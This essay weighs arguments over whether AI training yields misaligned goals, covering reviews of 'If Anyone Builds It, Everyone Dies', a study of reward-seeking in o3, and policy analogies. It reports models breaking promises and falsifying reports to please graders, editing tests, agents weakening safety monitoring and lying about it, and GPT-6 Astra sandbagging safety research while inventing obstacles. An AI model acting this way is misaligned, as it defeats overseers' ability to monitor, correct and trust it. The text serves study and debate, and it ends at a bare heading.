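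Bentham's Bulldog asked which of an AI's habits corresponds to liking sex. Harms offered a dozen, including being polite, refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, ending responses with a question and telling people what they want to hear. All of them were correlated with good results in training, and all would be bad as ultimate goals. The list makes the analogy more concrete, but it doesn't show that any model values these things for their own sake, since a model may behave politely without having politeness as an ultimate goal.

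Bentham's Bulldog also said that AI training carries out a long-term plan, which evolution can't do. Harms replied that neither process plans anything and that the people in charge of training do the planning. He accepts that this helps, and that having an intelligent designer who can "check, anticipate, and adapt" is a real difference between the two cases. This is a large concession, because dog breeders had the same advantage over natural selection and used it to produce friendly breeds such as the golden retriever.

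An odd goal also needn't be dangerous. Bentham's Bulldog expects training to select strongly against any attempt to disempower humanity. Harms answers that training can punish only what a model does during training, and he doubts that developers put many takeover attempts into their training data. He adds that an AI usually does worse when it runs short of time or computing power, so training might teach it to want such resources for their own sake. Researchers can test this version of instrumental convergence. But wanting more time for a task falls far short of Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

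How much should all this change anyone's estimate? Suppose we had no idea how often an optimising process produces minds that don't share its objective, and treated humanity as one fair sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a frequency from few cases, would put the chance that the next case turns out the same way at

(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

Counting millions of other species wouldn't help much, because one process produced them all and none of them can understand what fitness is. A probability of two-thirds would be alarming, but it is far from near-certainty, and it is the probability of minds with different goals, not of minds that kill everyone. Developers can plan ahead and access the network directly, which should lower the probability. The analogy shows that an optimising process can produce a capable mind with different goals, but the claim that AI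 training probably will do so needs evidence from AI training.

### Following the grader

Some of that evidence came in July 2026 from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study of models trained by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained this way does what its developers intend or what it thinks the grader will reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

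The researchers then changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task. A model that serves its developers should side with leadership each time, and a reward-seeker should side with the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

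The team first tried the method on three models, deliberately training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single RL run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping its word and finishing the job. It broke the promise this often:

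| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Switching the grader's preference from honesty to finishing the task multiplied the odds that the model broke a promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The late version still kept its word 91% of the time when it believed that the grader preferred honesty, so it had not simply become more dishonest. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

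The team found the same trend in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership and didn't mention the grader, which makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later versions learned more from documents.

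It is still one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. But there are signs of something similar elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled episodes from Claude Opus 4.8's training, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning had mentioned.

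These results don't fit the ice cream story very well. Yudkowsky and Soares said that developers would get goals they hadn't chosen, and OpenAI presumably did not choose this one. But they also said that such goals would be practically impossible to predict, and when training rewards a model for satisfying a grader, a model that tries to satisfy the grader is one of the easier outcomes to predict. The human equivalent would be someone who thinks constantly about how many copies of his genes he will leave. Selection couldn't have produced such people among our ancestors, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model can learn about graders and rewards from text before any grader scores its work.

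The slogan of Barnett and colleagues is better supported, since the late version of o3 responded to exactly what its training rewarded. But it isn't very reassuring, because developers get what they train for, which may differ from what they want.

The evolution analogy fits much better if reproduction stands for the developers' intention and pleasure stands for the grader's score. For our ancestors, sex was pleasant and tended to lead to children, until contraception separated the two. Likewise, a passing test usually means that a program works, until a model learns to edit the test. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that had learned to do this, both from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on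 Kimi K2.5, shifted by only 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

### Why would training favour the grader?

People often don't do the grading when an AI is trained. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. The scorer therefore rewards the agent for completing the task even when a person would have wanted it to stop.

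*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose training divides a fixed amount of practice equally among *N* environments. A habit that helps in only one of them gets 1/*N* of the practice, and a strategy that helps everywhere gets all of it. If the habit gains *a* from each unit of practice and the general strategy gains *b*, the general strategy gains more overall when

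N > a/b

A habit that is 20 times as useful where it applies therefore loses out once there are more than 20 environments. In the fuller toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can similarly make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

This counts against the hope, shared by MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog, that training in many different environments would produce good behaviour in new ones. It doesn't refute that hope, because variety helps any general strategy. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, is also useful nearly everywhere. Sincerely trying to do what people want is another general strategy, and it earns less reward than reward-seeking only in environments where the grader makes mistakes. The quality of the grading may therefore matter more than the number of environments.

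There is some evidence for the hopeful view. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved its behaviour on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment and got the same main result with one small open model, including in subject areas left out of the training. Their results with other models were much weaker, which they attributed to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room for improvement. These findings fit Barnett and colleagues' account of upbringing, but a reward-seeker that had learned that graders like truthfulness would improve on the same tests. Combining this training with Højmark's method could help distinguish the two explanations.

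### What biology can still contribute

People no longer need the ice cream example to show that training can produce goals nobody intended, because the late version of o3 shows it more directly. But AI researchers have begun to borrow something else from biology, its mathematical theory of selection.

The usual reason for treating evolution and machine learning separately is that evolution is "selectionist" and machine learning is "instructional". SensorimotorAI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light (Mani Hamidi)* (2026) explains that in evolution, variants arise without regard to what will succeed, and some persist, while in machine learning, including RL, an error or reward signal directs the change. RL on language models has something of both, because a model has to try a behaviour before a reward can strengthen it. The competition takes place inside a single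 network. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a model of training in which patterns of computation gain or lose influence through selection.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula inspired by population genetics. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's attempts, and that those attempts score higher than the rest by an average of *g*. If *L* is the logarithm of the odds that the behaviour appears, then

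dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. In the simplest models of natural selection, a gene with a fixed advantage gains log-odds at a constant rate however rare it is. Here the rate depends on how common the behaviour already is. One that appears in 1% of attempts gains about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them, even if both have the same advantage.

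A model's dispositions before RL therefore matter a lot, and they come largely from human writing, which has no counterpart in human evolution. This supports the view that trained AI will start out with recognisably human tendencies, good and bad. Those tendencies may not last, because the Beam developers also found that RL can dramatically change how common a behaviour is. Their formula at least makes predictions before training starts, and they compared these predictions with the results of 318 training runs.

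In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The paper reports that the framework held up across several RL pipelines, and offers it as a way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Researchers could test the argument about variety by training some models in a few environments and others in many, with the same computing power and equally fallible graders. If the argument is right, the models with more varied training should side with the grader more often.

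## Parables, certainty and whether the warning can be tested

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains very little research like Højmark's. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it for the general public, and nearly every chapter opens with a parable. One of its three parts is a story about Sable, an AI that takes over the world after engineers at an imaginary company called Galvanic leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. In the chapter on misalignment, Barnett and colleagues found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about another Galvanic AI, and effectively no experiments. The book's title doesn't include the word "probably", and a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying they "do not mean that as hyperbole".

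### Smug, or "not shrill"?

*Book Review*, from the AI news site Transformer, says the book's style is a bigger problem than its content and calls the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". One parable opens by reminding the reader that nothing like it ever happened, "it being just a parable". By contrast, the physician Mark Huntington (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review for the journal *Family Medicine*, found the tone "not shrill", unlike the predictions about Y2K, the computer failures that people feared in the year 2000.

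Four reviews cover every combination of liking or disliking the prose and accepting or doubting the argument, though they are too few to measure a correlation. Huntington liked the tone and seems to accept the warning, which he considers relevant to family doctors. Transformer's critic disliked the prose but agrees that developers must at some point stop until they know how to make advanced AI safe. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) that he liked the writing throughout, but the book did not persuade him of its thesis. In *Book Review*, from his newsletter Changing Lanes, Andrew Miller disliked the prose and found the argument incomplete.

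Readers have also described the same sentences as "smug" and "not shrill", and the danger from superintelligence can't depend on who is reading them. The Y2K bug, Huntington's own comparison, was a real fault that programmers spent years repairing, even though some predictions about it were shrill.

Miller's complaint about style is more practical. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to treat AI as seriously as they treated the Second World War, but they call nuclear holocaust "a bad day". He thinks such ironic understatement will put off the officials they need. One of his readers doubted this, since politicians seem to spend a lot of time on Twitter. Asking officials could settle whether the style puts them off, but it wouldn't test the warning itself.

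One objection to the book's storytelling is that a story can take the place of a premise in its argument. In the Sable story, companies contain their earlier models with "clever tricks", which fail once a model has "deep" abilities. Clara Collier, another reviewer, points out that if an author calls the safeguards shallow and the abilities deep, the safeguards are bound to fail. Their failure follows from the choice of adjectives, so readers learn nothing from it about real safeguards.

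Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are predicting only the outcome, not the steps that lead to it. They compare this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can be sure you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you. This is a fair point about prediction, but we already know that Carlsen is trying to win, and part of what they have to prove in the book is that a superintelligence would be playing against us.

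### One try

The book also has an argument that doesn't need a story. It runs roughly like this:

1. Some day an AI, or a group of AIs, will be able to take over the world if it tries.
2. If it tries, people won't get a chance to correct their mistake.
3. Developers can therefore test their safety methods only on AIs that are too weak to take over.
4. AIs that are strong enough will differ from the weaker ones in ways that matter.
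5. People seldom get hard technical projects right the first time, as space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security show.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the methods will fail the first time everyone's life depends on them. Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that AIs weak enough to study safely will unavoidably differ in many critical ways from the first AI that could defeat us, whether progress is fast or slow.

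Collier, in *More Was Possible* (September 2025), disagreed. She is worried about superintelligence herself, but thought the argument required a fast takeoff, which the book introduces in two sentences and never defends. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She recalled that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

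Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, answered with the analogy of an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers have learned about spacecraft is still relevant, but a failure would kill everyone. The analogy shows that people can learn from earlier work even when they get only one try. It doesn't show that the try will fail, and experience with spacecraft would make most people more hopeful about deflecting the asteroid.

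A reader of Harms's post quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. He seems right to me about where the argument is strong and where it is weak, so the main question is how much the earlier lessons will help.

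Harms had pointed out that Sable undergoes nothing like an intelligence explosion until it already controls the planet. Collier replied that she had used the most extreme version of the fast-takeoff idea, and agreed that this was inaccurate. But she still thought the story needed a radical break between Sable and earlier AIs, because Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. Another reader added that earlier models in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining, and that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had built its new way of reasoning. Collier admitted that she should have been more specific, but observed that Sable then develops a further language of thought that its makers can't read.

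Both sides have a point, because a quantity can rise smoothly and still cross a threshold on a particular day, as when a reservoir that fills by a centimetre a day finally overflows. The danger depends on whether anyone can tell how close the threshold is, and nobody can reliably measure an AI's ability to take over. Collier argues that any such measure would have to cover more than the AI itself, since success also depends on how people and other AIs respond. She adds that biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could design the necessary biological weapons without many slow experiments.

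The exchange was unusually productive, though not always polite. Collier had written that existing techniques do a reasonably good job of preventing open hostility like that which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney showed a journalist in 2023. Harms responded as if she had said that developers had solved alignment for present models, and offered to bet against that claim. When a reader pointed out the difference, Harms agreed that his anger had "turned into snark" there and said he regretted it.

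### Dragons, Microsoft and slow progress

Barnett raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. He expects waves of AI systems to take control gradually, rather than a single "it" that takes over, so no one release has to be perfect and developers can correct each one's faults in the next. Another reader replied that the argument needs only a "sufficiently critical try", meaning the first system that people can't contain if it turns out badly. To answer this, Barnett has to claim that every failure will remain containable.

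Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same answer in *What if AI is developed only slowly*, another page of their supplement. They say the point of no return comes when "any collection of those AIs" could take the planet's resources for itself.

Gradual progress makes each step smaller, but it also means more steps. If each upgrade after the point of no return has a 99% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that fifty upgrades are all safe is

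0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

Independence is the pessimistic assumption here, because later steps could be much safer than earlier ones if developers learn from each upgrade or if safe AIs help to check their successors. Slow progress can also make it harder to turn back. One reader of Harms's post estimated that over a tenth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, already depended on AI. Another observed that people were using this as an argument against a ban, which they could not have done five years earlier.

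Yudkowsky and Soares answer the hope that slow progress will save us with an analogy about enslaved dragons. They say it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth affects how safe they become. This objection is a little hasty, because an imaginary case can show that a conclusion doesn't follow, and this one shows that slow growth isn't enough by itself. But the analogy works only if the keepers learn nothing useful while the dragons are small and the dragons all agree with one another. Both assumptions are disputed. Collier, for instance, asked why every copy of Sable would stay loyal to the others throughout the takeover.

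Barnett and colleagues prefer their comparison with Microsoft, which is powerful but not all-powerful. They expect AIs to spend time at that level, where people can observe problems and correct them. They make the same argument about genetically engineering people to be smarter over many generations. Neither example helps much in judging whether good behaviour at one level of power predicts good behaviour at the next. Microsoft, for instance, is made up of people, who would mostly refuse to help exterminate humanity and would themselves die if it happened.

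### How certain is certain?

Collier's remaining complaint is about the title. She would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. But to justify the actual title, Yudkowsky and Soares must show that current plans will fail, not just that they might.

Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he argues that the world may look very different by then. Researchers may have had years of practice with powerful AIs, including plenty that did unintended and harmful things. Yudkowsky and Soares can justify their unqualified title only if none of these differences will change the outcome, and he says they barely address this in the book. A review in Lawfare, a national security publication, lists three questions that they leave open,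 including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of the book but concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares prove much less than they claim.

Miller makes the same criticism by counting premises. By his reckoning, everyone dies only if AI develops preferences, those preferences conflict with ours, it tries to eliminate us, it succeeds, and we can't learn to prevent this by trial and error. If each has probability *p* given the ones before it, the probability of all five is *p*⁵:

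| Probability of each premise | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

A reader who finds every premise very likely can therefore still be far from certain of the conclusion. But Miller goes too far when he says that if one link breaks, the case for halting AI development loses its urgency. He is right that a single false premise would defeat the argument, but nobody knows in advance which premises are false, and even a 33% chance that everyone will die would make the case urgent.

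Harms eventually agreed that the book doesn't establish certainty. He hopes it will persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous, but he would "raise an eyebrow" at anyone who became as confident as Yudkowsky just from reading it. Such confidence can help organise people, though it isn't evidence that they are right. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI what it could offer a funder that better-connected safety groups couldn't, and MIRI answered "moral clarity".

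### Science or theology?

The most serious charge against the book came in November 2025 from Barnett and colleagues, who called its theory unfalsifiable and its methods closer to theology than to science. They want a theory of training that makes testable predictions about today's models, and they don't demand an example of a murderous superintelligence.

They call the argument "theological" because it describes idealised, immensely powerful beings that don't exist, relies on long chains of abstract reasoning and allegory, and leads to a choice between salvation and extinction. They don't mean that it sounds religious or that it is false. This is a better criticism than comparing believers to a cult, because it addresses how believers argue rather than what they look like. But some of these features would also appear in a correct warning. Anyone who saw the danger in time would have to describe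 a being that did not exist yet, and reason about it before observing it. Someone giving a correct warning could still avoid vague definitions, so it is fair to count those against the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in their supplement. They list cases such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update, which they say fit a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, and that Hitler was human. They have a point, but their "human drives" theory isn't easy to refute either, because people have done so many terrible things that almost any misconduct by a model trained on their writing will resemble something people have done. One reader added that the label hardly matters, because a single superintelligent human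 with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a model's friendliness, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is absurd without specific evidence. A generous coworker and a cautious poisoner would both bring cookies, so the cookies have a likelihood ratio near one, and our confidence in him comes from the prior odds. Those odds are excellent because we have known many coworkers and very few were poisoners. We have no comparable experience with superintelligences, and neither side can establish prior odds for them by pointing to a model's friendliness.

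The main reply to the charge is that people can sometimes argue for a danger before they can observe it. A commenter on the essay wrote that if a person can think of a way to deceive the people training an AI, we have reason enough to worry that a more capable model will think of it too. An engineer can likewise calculate that a bridge that carries cars safely will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry. Watching cars cross won't show whether she or a more optimistic colleague is right, because both expect the cars to cross safely, but she can support her calculation with tests on steel. Barnett and colleagues are right that Yudkowsky and Soares have no equally well-tested theory of how training shapes goals, so their prediction is less well supported than the engineer's, whether or not it is true.

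MIRI also deserves less credit for its early warnings about misbehaving AI than its admirers sometimes give it, because AI researchers knew before MIRI existed that programs exploit badly designed rewards. Another commenter pointed to a 1998 paper in which a learning program controlled a simulated bicycle. The program was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not punished for riding away, so it rode in circles.

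Neither side has published a list of what it expects from present models, but their arguments imply something like this:

| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Will models behave well in most ordinary use? | Yes, because training rewards it | Yes, because training works |
| Will some do harmful things that nobody intended? | Yes, from strange motives | Yes, but rarely, and in familiar human ways |
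| Will anyone catch them plotting to kill everyone? | Not necessarily, since weak models couldn't succeed | Hardly ever |
| Will fixes keep working as models improve? | Less and less | Mostly, with further corrections |
| Will more capable models be easier to control? | No | Yes, as they were from GPT-1 to GPT-5 |

The first three rows are nearly useless as tests, because both sides expect to see much the same things. The last two are better, although a single model, good or bad, wouldn't refute either side.

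### What happened in 2026

During 2026 OpenAI reported a series of incidents in which its AI agents misbehaved. Some treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. In November the company reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on tasks it believed were safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities research, and that it didn't disclose this. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause.

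Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares can say that nobody chose this behaviour, that the model concealed it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. Those who agree with Barnett and colleagues can say that quietly doing poor work on a task one disapproves of is very human. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Sceptics can add that people found the problem, published it and can now work on it, as they did with earlier faults.

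Both sides can claim these cases, because finding a fault shows that it existed and that somebody was able to find it. Neither side expected models without faults. The number of published incidents doesn't help much to settle the disagreement either, since it depends on how many agents a company runs, how closely it watches them and how much it discloses.

The November report is more useful for judging whether newer models are easier to control. An earlier OpenAI model showed essentially no such gap, and the gap in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the idea that each version improves on the last, though a later version could still close the gap.

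It also matters for the "one try" dispute. In a passage that a reader quoted under Harms's post, MacAskill hopes that, if progress is gradual, people will use the current AI to help align a slightly better one, then use both to align the next. This only works if the current AI does honest work on safety. A model that does this work badly and hides it is a problem for that plan long before any AI could take over. But the problem appeared while developers could still do something about it, which is what Collier expected gradual progress to allow.

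### A reviewer's disclosure

Miller's main objection to the book was that it never shows that a capable AI must come to want anything, a gap in the argument that he called fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a self-driving taxi. An AI that has memorised a route through Toronto is useless in Los Angeles, so a good taxi has to model the streets of any city and plan its own way to the airport. They say that this flexibility brings something like wanting to arrive. Miller replied that a chess program defends its queen without wanting to, and that a taxi could find a way round a closed road in the same way.

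I think he was right that the taxi example doesn't show that an AI wants anything, but it may not need to. A chess program with no desires will still take your queen. If an AI reliably chooses actions that keep it running, it will be just as hard to switch off whether or not it wants to keep running.

When Miller reposted the review, he began with some evidence against his own argument. He described an experiment in which Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a transcript's author would be punished if they judged it negatively. About 74% of their judgements were positive. Models with no memory of the first exercise then graded the same transcripts, but were told that the author would be punished if they judged it positively. Only 3% of these judgements were positive. The odds of a positive judgement were about 92 times higher in the first case.

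This goes further than a chess program defending its queen. The models' task was only to grade the transcripts, yet what happened to the author afterwards largely determined their grades. The models also apparently steered towards sparing somebody, which is hardly an alien motive. So the result gives some support to the premise that AIs will come to want things, and rather less to the premise that they will want things we find strange. Miller concluded that the behaviour was "not yet a goal" but "a gesture toward one", and said that he was changing his view accordingly, though he did not change his view of the prose.

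## Electricity, pandemics or nuclear war: which past cases should AI be compared with?

Governments prefer to compare a new danger with one they have already handled, and the case they choose can influence what they do. Early debates about nanotechnology, for instance, relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms, according to LawAI's survey of metaphors. Some people now compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which makes emergency measures seem natural. Others compare it with electricity, which makes such measures seem absurd.

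### A one-sentence warning

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", just like reducing other dangers to whole societies, and gave nuclear war and pandemics as examples.

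The sentence compares only priorities, and two very different dangers can deserve the same priority. A 1% chance of losing all 8.1 billion people is an expected loss of 81 million lives, and so is a 10% chance of a war that would kill 810 million. People could sign the statement without believing that AI was as likely as a war to kill us, or would do it in a similar way. One signatory was the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who has studied why new technologies take so long to raise productivity. That delay is the main reason other people compare AI with electricity.

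Many readers took the statement to mean more than this. Roose described a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", which is fairly close to the original. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further and said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". He turned a claim about priorities into a claim about the size of the danger, and implied that experts agreed when they were divided.

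The organisers had encouraged this reading. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, they likened the growing concern about AI to early discussions of atomic energy and quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. His request is reasonable, but it compares AI with the bomb itself, a comparison the statement had avoided. The statement contains no argument and doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone, so its value as evidence depends on how well the signatories understand the subject.

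### What the past cases leave out

None of the usual source cases has all the features that make people worry about superintelligence:

| Past case | What it shares with advanced AI | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Rival countries fear falling behind, and a failure could kill people everywhere | Do nothing until people use them |
| Pandemics | Spread by copying, without anyone's permission | Cannot plan a way round a quarantine |
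| Electricity | Is useful in almost every kind of work | Has no goals and cannot design its successor |
| Nuclear power | Brings large benefits and a risk of accidents | Cannot copy itself or move |

The nuclear comparison works best for the behaviour of governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. A rival could win, or the race could start a war, and both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third danger, that people could lose control to the AI itself, is new. Studying the Cold War can help with the first two, but it is less useful for the third because nuclear weapons had no plans of their own.

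David Manheim, who had objected to Barnett's extrapolation from current trends, argues that biological risk is also a poor comparison. A pathogen attacks human bodies, which have evolved defences over a very long time and which medicine understands increasingly well. An AI could also attack computers, power supplies, financial systems and politics, most of which were not designed to withstand such attacks. Pandemic planners also have reporting rules, laboratory standards and a treaty against biological weapons. When Manheim wrote, AI had few equivalents, and he thought many researchers opposed having any.

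The missing institutions are a weaker objection, because people can build them, as they did for disease. The difference in what an attacker can reach will probably last longer. Manheim's argument is a good reason not to copy pandemic policy for AI, but it doesn't count against the 2023 statement. If AI threatens more kinds of target and there are fewer defences against it, that would be a reason to give it higher priority.

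### Forty years of dynamos

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed the rival comparison in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that we should expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity.

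Their argument depends on distinguishing four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Individuals and firms then have to adopt the products, and diffusion is the spread of that adoption through society. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

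Electrification is their main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by installing electric power in their existing buildings. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers.

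AI has already had comparable trouble in medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use to a doctor still deciding whether to treat. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such caution will keep AI adoption slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan says AI will transform society "over decades."

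In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the well-known *AI 2027* scenario, rejects the claims that AI will spread slowly and that its speed is strictly limited. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, makes a different objection, that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier change. This seems right. Humans took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world, and mammoths still died out.

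The comparison also deliberately leaves out the later stages of the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but see no need to look further ahead because they reject a fast takeoff. They say someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. But the analogy can't support rejecting a fast takeoff, because the dispute is about what happens if AI designs its successors, which steam engines did not do.

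### Resilience or restriction?

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to favour nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can help hospitals and power grid operators find and fix weaknesses in their software.

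Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting access to AI for practical reasons. Too many people already know how to build capable models, so restrictions would need ever more surveillance to work. Restrictions can also fail all at once if somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. And they put power in the hands of a few companies and governments, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor more than rogue machines do.

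In May 2026 they added, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that made nuclear nonproliferation at least partly enforceable. They estimated that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. Researchers at MIRI think chips are a bottleneck. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a highly concentrated supply chain. They propose a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than sixteen leading chips. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

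The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The need for this restriction partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point. Chips are a real bottleneck, but research keeps easing it, which would make a ban harder to enforce each year.

Relying on resilience also has a weakness, because an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Kapoor and Narayanan granted this about attackers in the 2026 essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of jobs but not their account of danger. The electricity comparison is therefore much less reassuring about weapons than about jobs. A misaligned AI wouldn't have to wait for offices to reorganise either.

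Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misalignment is that organisations give a system serious responsibilities only after it has done well in minor ones. If someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it robs the shop, nobody will put it in charge of a factory. This practice should catch a machine that takes its orders too literally, but it is much less likely to catch one that behaves well in order to be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as "a mere engineering problem". They may be right, but the comparison with electricity can't help us decide, because electrical machines can't deceive people.

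For accidents, they recommend comparing AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to run unsafe reactors, because the damage from a bad reactor falls mainly on the country that built it. The distinction is useful, but fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, and software crosses borders even more easily.

They also admit that some of their proposals could backfire. Releasing models openly would spread defensive tools and prevent monopolies, but it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. Whether that is wise depends on how likely a superintelligence is and how much warning people would get, so choosing a policy still requires an answer to the question that the comparison with electricity was meant to settle.

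### Twenty-four technologies and no extinctions

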